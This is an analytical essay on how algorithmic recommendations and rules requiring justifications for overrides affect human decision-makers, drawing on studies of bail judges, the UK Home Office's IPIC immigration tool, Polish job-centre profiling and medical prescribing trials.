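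But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases gives the estimate in the third row, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the line.

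The 80% figure is rough because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. The last row of the table provides further evidence, since bail without money also became much more common for defendants with no record and a minor charge, whom a judge can recognize as low-risk without an algorithm.

Albright also cites Hausman's work on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman's study, unlike the Kentucky one, cannot separate the effect of removing the recommendations from the effect of changing the predictions.

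### Cover, obedience or convenience

If the recommendation had worked only by informing judges, it should have changed nothing, so Albright argues that it changed how much a mistake would hurt them. In her model, judges care only about their reputation, which suffers when they release someone who then offends or misses court. It also suffers when they detain someone, because nobody can check whether the detention was necessary. It does not suffer when the public can see that they were right. A recommendation to release reduces the harm from a mistaken release, because part of the blame goes to whoever set the recommendation. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City regularly told their courtrooms that the law had left them no choice about releasing people.

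Albright's wording has become more cautious. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* refers to "reputational cover" for visible mistakes such as violent rearrests. The 2025 version refers to reduced liability, and the current abstract says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

The caution is justified because the design separates the recommendation only from the risk information. The duty to give a reason and the legislature's instruction to release people began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same cases. Judges may have set money bail less often because they feared blame less, because they were obeying the law, or because agreeing was easier than explaining a departure. The court data do not show what they were worried about.

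### When a recommendation becomes the default

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) sets out a general model of this problem. A judge chooses between detention, the safe action, and release, the risky one. The loss is c_J if the judge jails someone needlessly and c_R if the judge releases someone who offends or misses court. The judge also incurs a personal penalty for a mistake made against the recommendation, x_R for a mistaken release or x_J for a mistaken detention. Unlike the loan officer's blame thresholds, c_J and c_R include the harm a mistake does to others.

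Suppose, as an invented example, that c_J = 1, c_R = 3, x_R = 2 and x_J = 1.

| Recommendation | Judge detains if the risk exceeds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | c_J / (c_J + c_R) | 25% |
| Detain | c_J / (c_J + c_R + x_R) | 17% |
| Release | (c_J + x_J) / (c_J + c_R + x_J) | 40% |

Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, but the judge learns in court that the defendant has a new job and a sister who will drive him to the hearing. Taking this and the recommendation into account, she puts the risk at 20%. Based on the harm alone, she should release him. But with the penalty, she detains him despite what she learned in court.

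The model fits Kentucky imperfectly, because a recommendation to release matters in the model only if judges are penalized for mistaken detention, and McLaughlin and Spiess themselves observe that such mistakes usually stay hidden. If x_J is zero, the release threshold returns to 25%. Albright's version avoids this problem because following the recommendation makes a mistaken release less harmful to the judge. If c_R falls from 3 to 2, the threshold rises to 33%.

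McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden on every departure, even a correct one, such as having to give a reason. If a judge minds that burden a third as much as a needless detention, the threshold again rises to 33%. Protection from blame and the inconvenience of explaining a departure can therefore lead to the same decisions. Researchers would need a court that introduced one without the other to tell which one affected the judges.

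The penalty may exist even when nobody reviews the judge's decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same behaviour follows if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. A judge might regret a mistake more because the algorithm had recommended otherwise.

One proposal is to make fewer recommendations of the kind that people are afraid to overrule. An algorithm could also return "don't know" in borderline cases. Even withholding the risk score in those cases can improve decisions, although it discards information, because the judge is then free to act on what she knows.

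All this assumes that the judge and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, a judge who follows recommendations too readily may be doing what the designer wanted. Kentucky's legislature wanted more defendants released than the state's judges did, so the judges' extra deference was arguably a success.

### How judges' overrides perform

The importance of the pressure judges feel to agree with an algorithm depends on what they would do otherwise. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and over half of those to detain.

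A judge might have a high override rate only because they are more lenient or stricter than the algorithm's designers. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have offended or missed court had the algorithm released the 80% it scored as safest.

Nobody knows how the defendants a judge jailed would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so lenient judges released many of the kinds of people whom strict judges jailed. The researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

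On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

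Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court administrator who ranked judges by agreement rate would learn almost nothing about which of them to trust. Pressure to agree would probably improve most judges' decisions in this city, but it would also discourage some of the few judges whose overrides were useful.

### Judges facing re-election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines how public scrutiny affects bail judges' decisions to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. The study covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges. Voters elect judges in many American states, and 17 of the judges in the study faced re-election in 2017, according to the paper's appendix.

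Just before the election, those judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but soon afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct rates changed little, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

This looks like an attempt to avoid blame, since a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain is easy for opponents to attack. However, an election both draws more attention to a judge's decisions and makes the judge's job depend on what people think of them. Almog makes this point about the study, and it was one reason for varying only visibility among the freelancers. Detention is also the harsher choice whatever the algorithm recommends, so some judges may simply have wanted to look tough on crime.

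The judges followed the algorithm's recommendations more when more people were watching, whereas the freelancers followed the AI's less. The freelancers' evaluator saw how often they had changed their minds, but voters are more likely to hear about one disastrous release. Almog suggests that a judge could come to share the freelancers' worry if her colleagues noticed that she hardly ever overrode the algorithm and thought less of her for it.

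### Whom the public blames

The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that if a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits a crime, critics can point to the score, so "the safer route for the judge is to simply adopt the automated recommendation". Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way.

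Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. They rated how much they blamed the judge. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to imprison the driver. The first experiment pooled two samples representative of the US population, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and one of 1,842 people.

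| Judge's decision | Change in blame compared with deciding alone |
|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | +9% of the scale |
| Rejected the algorithm | +6% of the scale |

If anything, following the algorithm made things slightly worse for the judge. The two figures do not differ significantly, and advice from a probation officer had similar effects. People blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less. The advice also did not affect whether they would vote for the judge. In a second experiment with a new representative sample, the small increases were no longer statistically significant.

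Opposite reactions may cancel out in the averages. In the second experiment, people who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for rejecting the algorithm, while those who distrusted experts tended to blame the judge less. Some respondents also blamed a judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, because they felt the judge had given up the duty to think independently.

On this evidence, ordinary members of the public neither blame a judge less for following the algorithm nor blame a judge more for departing from it, at least after a mistaken release. The experiments did not test mistaken detentions, and they cannot reproduce a campaign in which an opponent repeats the same accusation for weeks. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man who had received low bail committed a lethal crime, and Albright recounts that the backlash arose partly because the bail did not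 match the risk assessment. So a judge has reason to fear a few determined critics even if the average voter would be fair.

Judges may also be wrong about how the public would react. A judge who believes that following a recommendation will protect her from blame has a reason to follow it, even if she is mistaken.

### Why judges still override so often

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Judges should be afraid to give up the algorithm's cover in these cases, so the high rate of release suggests that cover is less valuable to them than Surden supposes. Some of these overrides may be less bold than they look, because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who pays money bail as released, and the judge may have set an amount that she did not expect the defendant to find.

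Kentucky's judges went against recommendations just as readily in the other direction. Adding Albright's 15 points to the starting rate of 31% gives about 46%, so judges still demanded money or refused release in more than half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise, even though they had to say a few words on the phone to do so.

These figures are consistent with protection from blame affecting close calls. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 25% to 33% changes the decision for a defendant whose risk the judge puts at 30%, but not for one she puts at 60%. Many judges evidently disagreed with Kentucky's legislature too strongly for a little protection from blame to change their decisions.

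Judges also varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, according to an American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia. The brief found that the reforms had little or no effect on the number of people in jail. Albright measured the first bail decision, not time in jail, and some of the people whom the recommendation spared from money bail might otherwise have paid it and gone home.

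## Immigration and job-centre officials who must give reasons only when they disagree

Immigration officials in Britain and job-centre clerks in Poland have used software that required them to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for following one. Kentucky's judges worked under a similar rule. Critics say such rules encourage officials to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

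That is plausible, but neither government compared offices that had the rule with offices that didn't. The evidence shows what officials had to do and some of what they did. Randomised evidence on written justifications comes from medicine.

### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation in IPIC

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which people its staff should act on next. It first piloted the tool in 2016. A recommendation may concern preparing someone's removal from the country, tracing a person who has stopped reporting to the authorities, or passing someone's details to another public body, such as the health service.

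The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals under freedom-of-information law and analysed them in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint to the data-protection regulator. The caseworker's screen has sections on the person's documents, family, vulnerabilities and any barriers to removal. Several manuals include instructions to check the main case databases, but none has guidance on how to weigh what caseworkers find there.

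| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | One choice from a menu, with an optional box for details |
| Other work | Entering the action in the main casework system | Updating other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again |
| Time allowed for a change of mind | 5 days | 20 days |

The time limits apply to most uses of IPIC. For people refused status under the scheme for European Union citizens, staff can change an answer only until the next weekly batch arrives. Caseworkers can also put a recommendation on hold, for example to consult a manager, but they must give a reason for this too.

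According to the manuals, the reasons for rejection help to identify faults in the rules or the data. This is sensible because a rejection suggests that something went wrong. But when a caseworker accepts a bad recommendation, there is no rejection or written reason to point to the fault.

Privacy International argues that scrutiny is discouraged because caseworkers can accept a recommendation without giving a reason and have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. An acceptance is more likely to harm the person concerned, and caseworkers have only five days to reverse it. However, the five days may simply be the delay before the Home Office acts on the case. A longer delay would give caseworkers more time to reconsider, but it would not make rejecting a recommendation easier in the first place.

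Accepting a recommendation is not always less work than rejecting it. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation that someone should report to the authorities digitally must then set that person up on the digital system, which could take longer than choosing a reason for rejection from a menu. The Home Office would have to time both to know which is easier.

### The Home Office's reply and the regulator's case

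The Home Office described IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, in an earlier dispute over the manuals. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reports the ministry's statement that IPIC applies business rules, which include or exclude cases according to set conditions, and is not trained on data. The ministry also said that staff make the decisions, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it has "no targets on levels of accept and rejects".

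The ICO accepted this description, but it was deciding only whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and it did not examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations. The Home Office also told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, although Privacy International points out that the Home Office's own data-protection assessment had accepted that it does.

In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International had asked what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when they face "punishing targets and casework backlogs". This doesn't necessarily contradict the Home Office, because a manager who expects 40 decisions a day gives staff a reason to choose the quicker answer, even without setting a target for how often they agree with the tool.

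IPIC also keeps each recommendation for at least five years, and users can look up whether a colleague accepted or rejected it and when. Staff with "manager" access, who are not necessarily senior, can produce reports on everything done in the system over a chosen period. The manuals do not show whether supervisors judge caseworkers by these reports, so it is unclear how much pressure caseworkers feel from being watched, if any.

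Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, asking the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with IPIC and a related tool for electronic tagging, or at least to bring both within the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. The Home Office has kept IPIC, which Chiusi (2026) lists in *Automated Discrimination* among the systems on trial or in use in British immigration. The ICO has a temporary head because the Information Commissioner resigned in June 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*.

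The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026 over a different system, a border watch-list system called Helios. According to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the ministry introduced Helios without a dedicated way for staff to report mistakes in people's records. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported mistakes because they did not know how. A manager who counted only the reports would have thought the data more accurate than it was. Counts of rejected recommendations can likewise make an AI tool look more accurate than it is if rejecting is difficult.

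### What the Home Office's evaluation found

An evaluation of the IPIC pilot, which the Home Office released only as a redacted summary, noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International presents this as a sign that the ministry recognised the risk of rubber-stamping. But acceptance would also rise if the business rules selected more suitable cases than the old process did. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing which accepted cases were suitable.

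The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, and it proposed changing the menu. Perhaps the menu lacked the reasons staff needed, or they chose the option that took the least thought. Either way, their answers would have been little help in finding faults in the rules. Giving a reason also seems to have been only a small burden. Having to pick one vague menu option is unlikely to deter a caseworker who is sure that a recommendation is wrong, though it might deter a tired caseworker with a slight doubt.

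Solicitors at Duncan Lewis looked for traces of IPIC in their clients' immigration files. Privacy International says the examples they found were clear-cut, such as people who needed an emergency travel document, and infers that caseworkers did not weigh harder cases properly. If so, requiring officials to give reasons only when they disagree could be part of the cause, since it is easier to name a missing passport than to explain how several smaller concerns add up. But clear-cut cases may also be the easiest to recognise in a file, and one firm's clients are not a random sample.

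The tagging tool is an example of how the available choices can produce a low figure. Officials reviewed the electronic monitoring of people on immigration bail 1,768 times between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case.

| Result of review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the ankle tag | 1,542 | 87.2% |
| Changed to a handheld tracking device | 210 | 11.9% |
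| Ended monitoring | 16 | 0.9% |

The tool could recommend only the tag or the handheld device, and it generated no form for ending monitoring. The 0.9% is therefore not an override rate, and it is weak evidence of how willing officials were to disagree. They may have found the option hard to use or thought monitoring was justified.

According to Privacy International's reading of the manuals, quality checkers for these reviews could send back a decision to replace the tag with the lighter device, but could only report feedback on a decision to keep the tag. Officials who wanted to avoid having work returned therefore had a reason to keep the tag, even if the tool recommended removing it. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort, although Privacy International has seen a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated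 recommendation.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software then scored how far the person was from the labour market, for instance because of age or a long spell without work, and how ready they seemed to return to it. The combined score determined the person's profile, and therefore what help the job centre could offer. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as hardest to place, could not use many of the ordinary programmes.

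The clerk could change the profile but had to record a justification. Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system with the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reported for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the computer's decisions. The reasons given were that clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from supervisors, and believed the process was objective.

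Only the first two reasons fit the idea that the rule suppressed disagreement. A clerk who thinks the computer is objective has no disagreement to suppress, and would accept its answer even if changing it took no effort. People may also misjudge their own motives or make them sound better, since it is more comfortable to say they had no time than to admit they didn't think about it.

The figure counts only recorded changes. Clerks entered the answers that produced the score, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could have interpreted an ambiguous answer more generously without having to justify it. If many clerks did this, the official override rate would understate how often they influenced the result.

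Poland abandoned the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had not given the system a proper legal basis. The ruling did not settle why clerks so rarely changed a profile.

### What a low override rate can mean

Judges in Kentucky departed from the recommendation in more than half of cases under a similar rule. Requiring reasons only for disagreement is evidently not enough to produce the near-total agreement seen in Poland. But judges have far more independence than job-centre clerks, and saying "flight risk" aloud takes less effort than writing a justification that a supervisor may read.

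Each explanation for a low rate predicts something that an employer could look for.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Giving a reason is a deterrent | Overrides rise in randomly chosen offices that drop the requirement |
| Staff are short of time | The same staff override less often when their queues are longer, on similar cases |
| Staff fear their supervisors | Overrides rise when supervisors cannot see who made them |
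| Staff lack information | Overrides rise when staff receive fuller files |
| The recommendations are good | Independent reviewers, who have not seen the recommendation, nearly always reach the same answer |

Several explanations may be true at once. The first four tests show only what makes people disagree with the computer more often, which is an improvement only if most of the extra overrides are right. The last test is therefore the most important, and it requires someone to review cases where the official and the computer agreed.

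Suppose officials reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations, and all ten rejections are right. Reviewers then decide a random sample of 200 accepted cases from scratch and find 18 mistakes, or 9%. That implies about 89 mistakes among the 990 accepted cases, so the officials caught only about one bad recommendation in ten. If the reviewers instead find no mistakes, the low override rate looks much more reasonable. Even then, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 mistaken acceptances, more than the 10 bad recommendations the officials caught.

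The Home Office already does some sampling. In the part of IPIC used for sharing cases with other agencies, checkers examine selected cases and can overturn the caseworker's answer. For digital reporting, officials can review reports on the recommendations that staff have put into effect. The Home Office also told Privacy International that it checks a random sample of data from its business rules every year. These checks would measure caseworkers' mistakes only if reviewers also decided afresh the cases where caseworkers accepted the recommendation, without seeing the first answer.

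### Asking for reasons on both sides

An employer could remove the imbalance by asking for a reason whichever answer the official gives. In the earlier model of blame, a person overrides when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds (c_o + j)/(c_a + c_o), where j is the effort of justifying an override. If justifying agreement takes effort k, the threshold becomes:

(c_o + j − k)/(c_a + c_o)

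With equal blame for both mistakes (c_o = c_a = 1) and j = 0.2, the threshold for overriding the machine is 0.6 under a one-sided rule. It returns to 0.5 if agreement requires an equally laborious reason. An official who is 55% sure that the machine is wrong would agree with it under the first rule and override it under the second.

Reasons for agreement would also make the record more informative. "No barrier in the case database, passport valid until March" indicates that a caseworker checked something, unlike "agree with recommendation". But officials can copy and paste such reasons, and writing them takes time. If each reason takes a minute and officials override 1% of 1,000 recommendations, explaining only the overrides takes ten minutes, while explaining every decision takes nearly 17 hours. Staff who are already short of time might then check less.

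Asking for reasons in only a sample of cases takes less time, but its effect depends on how the sample is chosen. If the employer asks for reasons for every override and for a random 10% of agreements, the expected effort of agreeing is only 0.02 and the threshold falls only from 0.6 to 0.59. Auditors would have some reasons for agreement to read, but rejecting would still be more work in nearly every case. A better design would pick 10% of cases in advance and require a reason only in those, whether the official agrees or disagrees. That would keep the threshold at 0.5 throughout and take 100 minutes per 1,000 cases. However, most overrides would no longer include an explanation, and the Home Office says it needs explanations to find faults in its rules. It could still invite voluntary explanations, or ask a separate team to follow up rejected cases.

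### Following advice selectively

An override rate can also seem acceptable while officials treat groups of people differently. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, and the last two tested for this "selective adherence". Participants received a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert and made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts.

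The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the human expert. The second, with 904, also found no such difference, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. They did this whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the experiment did not vary exposure to the scandal, and civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons. Because the positive finding comes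 from members of the public, the evidence does not establish that officials follow advice selectively. The experiment on accountability that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc propose would test for the same bias.

Requiring reasons only for disagreement is a poor way to catch this bias. Suppose IPIC makes 100 recommendations about each of two nationalities, and ten in each group are wrong. A caseworker who rejects eight of the wrong recommendations in one group and two in the other has an override rate of 5%, the same as a colleague who rejects five in each. All ten of her rejections are right, and she can give a good reason for each. The evidence of unequal treatment is in the eight wrong recommendations she accepted for the second group, which she never had to explain.

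## Doctors asked to write a justification in the patient's record

Medical researchers have randomly assigned some people to give a reason when they disagree and compared them with people who didn't have to, which neither the Home Office nor Poland's job centres did. In the best-known trial, doctors who had to justify certain antibiotics in the patient's record prescribed fewer of them, but most of the difference disappeared within a year after the researchers switched off the prompts asking for a justification.

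The software in these trials followed fixed rules instead of learning from data. It used details such as the patient's age and diagnosis to check orders against guidelines, and displayed a warning when they conflicted. The trials therefore show how doctors react to having to explain themselves, but not how they treat AI that learns from data, whose advice may be harder to predict or check.

### The antibiotic trial

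In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. They looked at antibiotic prescribing for infections such as colds and acute bronchitis, for which antibiotics are rarely appropriate. They trained all the clinicians on the guidelines and randomly assigned each practice none, some or all of three measures.

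Under "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections was asked to explain why in a text box, and the explanation appeared in the patient's record. Clinicians who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the software entered "No justification given" for colleagues to see. Those who cancelled the order did not need to write anything. "Suggested alternatives" was a screen offering other treatments, with no request for a reason. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email comparing the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

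| Measure | Prescribing rate at start | After 18 months | Extra reduction compared with control, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Prescribing nearly halved even in the control practices, perhaps because of the training, a wider trend or the knowledge that researchers were counting prescriptions. A clinic that introduced the text box without a control group would have attributed a fall of 18 percentage points to the box instead of 7. Prescribing for these infections also fell across an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the three measures had a significant effect on it.

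Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) describes the two successful measures as preventing one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. This figure is consistent with the sum of their effects. Justification alone prevented about one unnecessary prescription for every 14 visits.

The trial does not establish that asking for a reason works better than suggesting other treatments, because the intervals for the two effects overlap widely. It also cannot separate the effort of writing a reason from the prospect of someone reading it, because the same clinicians faced both.

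### After the prompts stopped

Linder and colleagues followed the practices for another 12 months after all three measures ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates, which differ slightly from the trial's final figures because the follow-up estimated them again.

| Measure | Rate when measures ended | Rate a year later | Gap from control, in percentage points |
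|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 → 3.0 |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 → 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 → 5.5 |

A year later, only the peer-comparison practices still prescribed significantly less than the control practices. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts stopped appearing, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their "professional self-image". A pharmacist interviewed by CIDRAP attributed the emails' effect to competitiveness and "public shaming". But shaming fits the justifications better, since colleagues could read them in the record, and the justifications' effect faded faster.

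The rebound after the text box was removed suggests that having to write reasons influenced clinicians mainly while they were ordering antibiotics, and didn't teach them to think differently about the drugs. An employer who wants the same effect from a decision log would probably have to keep requiring reasons.

The effect of peer comparison can also fade. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, which covered 29 practices, prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% during a programme of training and peer feedback, then rose to 28.9% after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the reduction. The study compared time periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes may have contributed.

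### Trials with other drugs and tests

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) tested similar prompts with 371 clinicians at 60 practices in and around Chicago. A warning appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, for a man of 76 or older, or a urine test without a specific reason for a woman of 65 or older. The warning described possible harms and what colleagues did or guidelines advised, and asked for a justification. According to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*, the PSA alert told clinicians that if they gave no reason, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record".

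After 18 months, the change in the annual rate of PSA testing was 8.7 tests per 100 patients lower in the group that received prompts than in the group that received only training. For urine tests, the difference was 5.5. The PSA result came mostly from a rise in the training-only group, while testing in the prompt group hardly changed. Because of an error in the randomisation, practices in the prompt group had also started with a higher average rate, 30.9 tests per 100 patients against 18.7, so the two groups might have moved closer together even without the prompts.

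The same trial included a warning about overtreating diabetes that did not ask doctors for a reason. It had a much smaller effect, 1.4 fewer overtreated patients per 100. The lack of a required justification may not explain the difference, because reducing a medicine that a patient already takes is harder than not ordering a test.

HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose again in the year after the prompts stopped, while urine testing stayed lower than in the control group. Clinicians had been asked to justify both tests, so the effect of a justification requirement can last after the requirement ends.

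In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) studied opioid prescribing for 22,616 patients with new pain at 48 practices. None of the patients had taken opioids in the previous year. All 525 clinicians saw a guideline when they ordered an opioid. Some also had to justify the order, received emails comparing them with their peers, or both.

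| Group | Patients prescribed an opioid |
|---|---|
| Guideline only | 4.2% |
| Justification | 3.6% |
| Peer comparison | 2.6% |
| Both | 1.9% |

After adjustment for differences between practices, justification reduced the odds of a prescription by an estimated 26%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. The odds were 40% lower with peer comparison, a statistically significant difference, but a similar difference had appeared before the peer comparison emails began. Clinicians may have been anticipating the emails, or the practices may have differed from the start.

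Opioid prescribing rates were well below the 15% to 20% that Kraemer and colleagues had expected, so the trial had far fewer prescriptions to prevent than planned. Unlike the antibiotic trial, it also added no line to the record when a clinician gave no justification, because the health systems' IT committees had asked the researchers not to. Leaving the box empty was therefore less embarrassing, which could have weakened the effect, but no trial has tested the effect of that line alone.

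### Avoiding the prompt

Clinicians can avoid some of these prompts by changing what else they record. If a doctor enters a urinary symptom before ordering a urine test, the warning does not appear and the researchers do not count the test as unnecessary. The entry improves the record if the patient has the symptom and falsifies it if she doesn't, but she is tested either way. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish overtesting from missing documentation in their data, and Kraemer and colleagues could not check whether clinicians had changed their diagnosis codes.

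A review of 54 randomised trials, *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, suggests that prompts in medical records may make doctors' notes more complete and accurate. The evidence that they improve clinical outcomes is less consistent.

### Why the result supports both hopes and fears

The antibiotic trial supports the hope that a decision log can improve professional judgment with little burden. Doctors could still prescribe, and asking them to type a justification was enough to prevent some bad decisions. The request worked on experienced professionals, unlike the accountability that experimenters imposed on airline pilots.

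Meeker and colleagues counted only visits where an antibiotic was rarely appropriate. Nearly every prescription that the written justification prevented would probably have been a mistake, so doctors would have improved whether they thought harder or simply complied. In the earlier model of blame, the effort of writing a justification raises the threshold for overriding the AI, whether the person or the AI is right.

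Suppose doctors override 20 of 100 recommendations, and requiring a justification stops 7 of those overrides at random. If 18 of the 20 overrides are mistaken, the requirement prevents an average of 6.3 mistakes and 0.7 good decisions, so doctors make 5.6 more correct decisions per 100. If the recommendations are poor and only 5 of the overrides are mistaken, it prevents an average of 1.75 mistakes and 5.25 good decisions, so doctors make 3.5 fewer correct decisions per 100. Overrides fall by the same amount in both cases. The second case shows the same problem as the forecasting experiments, where people conformed to a bad rule.

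Even a sound guideline can lead doctors to change some patients' treatment too much. In Persell and colleagues' trial, very high blood sugar became slightly more common, by about 0.5 per 100 patients, among diabetes patients whose treatment had previously been too aggressive. The warning in that trial did not ask doctors for a reason, but requiring a justification would add to the pressure to follow the guideline.

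The designer also chooses which decision needs explaining. The University of Pennsylvania's PAIR Center describes a trial in 17 intensive care units in which clinicians in one group had to document whether they had offered seriously ill patients comfort-focused care and, if not, explain why. CAPC's *Clinical Trial Evaluates Electronic Nudges to Improve ICU Clinicians' Serious Illness Communication* reports that 10.9% of patients went on to hospice care with this prompt and 7.3% without it. The prompt did not significantly change deaths or the trial's main outcome, length of hospital stay. Whether more hospice care was an improvement depends on what those patients wanted, which the rate does not measure.

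### What clinicians write

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examined 560 justifications from three pilot studies in Chicago. The prompts concerned opioids, risky combinations of medicines in older people, and PSA and urine tests. Clinicians wrote something in 64% of the encounters. In the rest, they let the software record that they had given no justification.

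The average entry was 29 characters long, about the length of "has tried 4 other therapies". Many clinicians named only a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety". Others added context or mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes with the single word "discussed". The most common generic entry was some version of "benefits outweigh risk".

Three physicians on the research team rated whether each justification was clinically appropriate. They rated 65% of the justifications "uncertain" and had to discuss 70% before agreeing on a score. They read only the justifications, not the rest of the record, so they were judging the text rather than the doctors' actual reasons. A doctor who wrote "acute pain" may have had excellent reasons that an auditor could not learn from the log.

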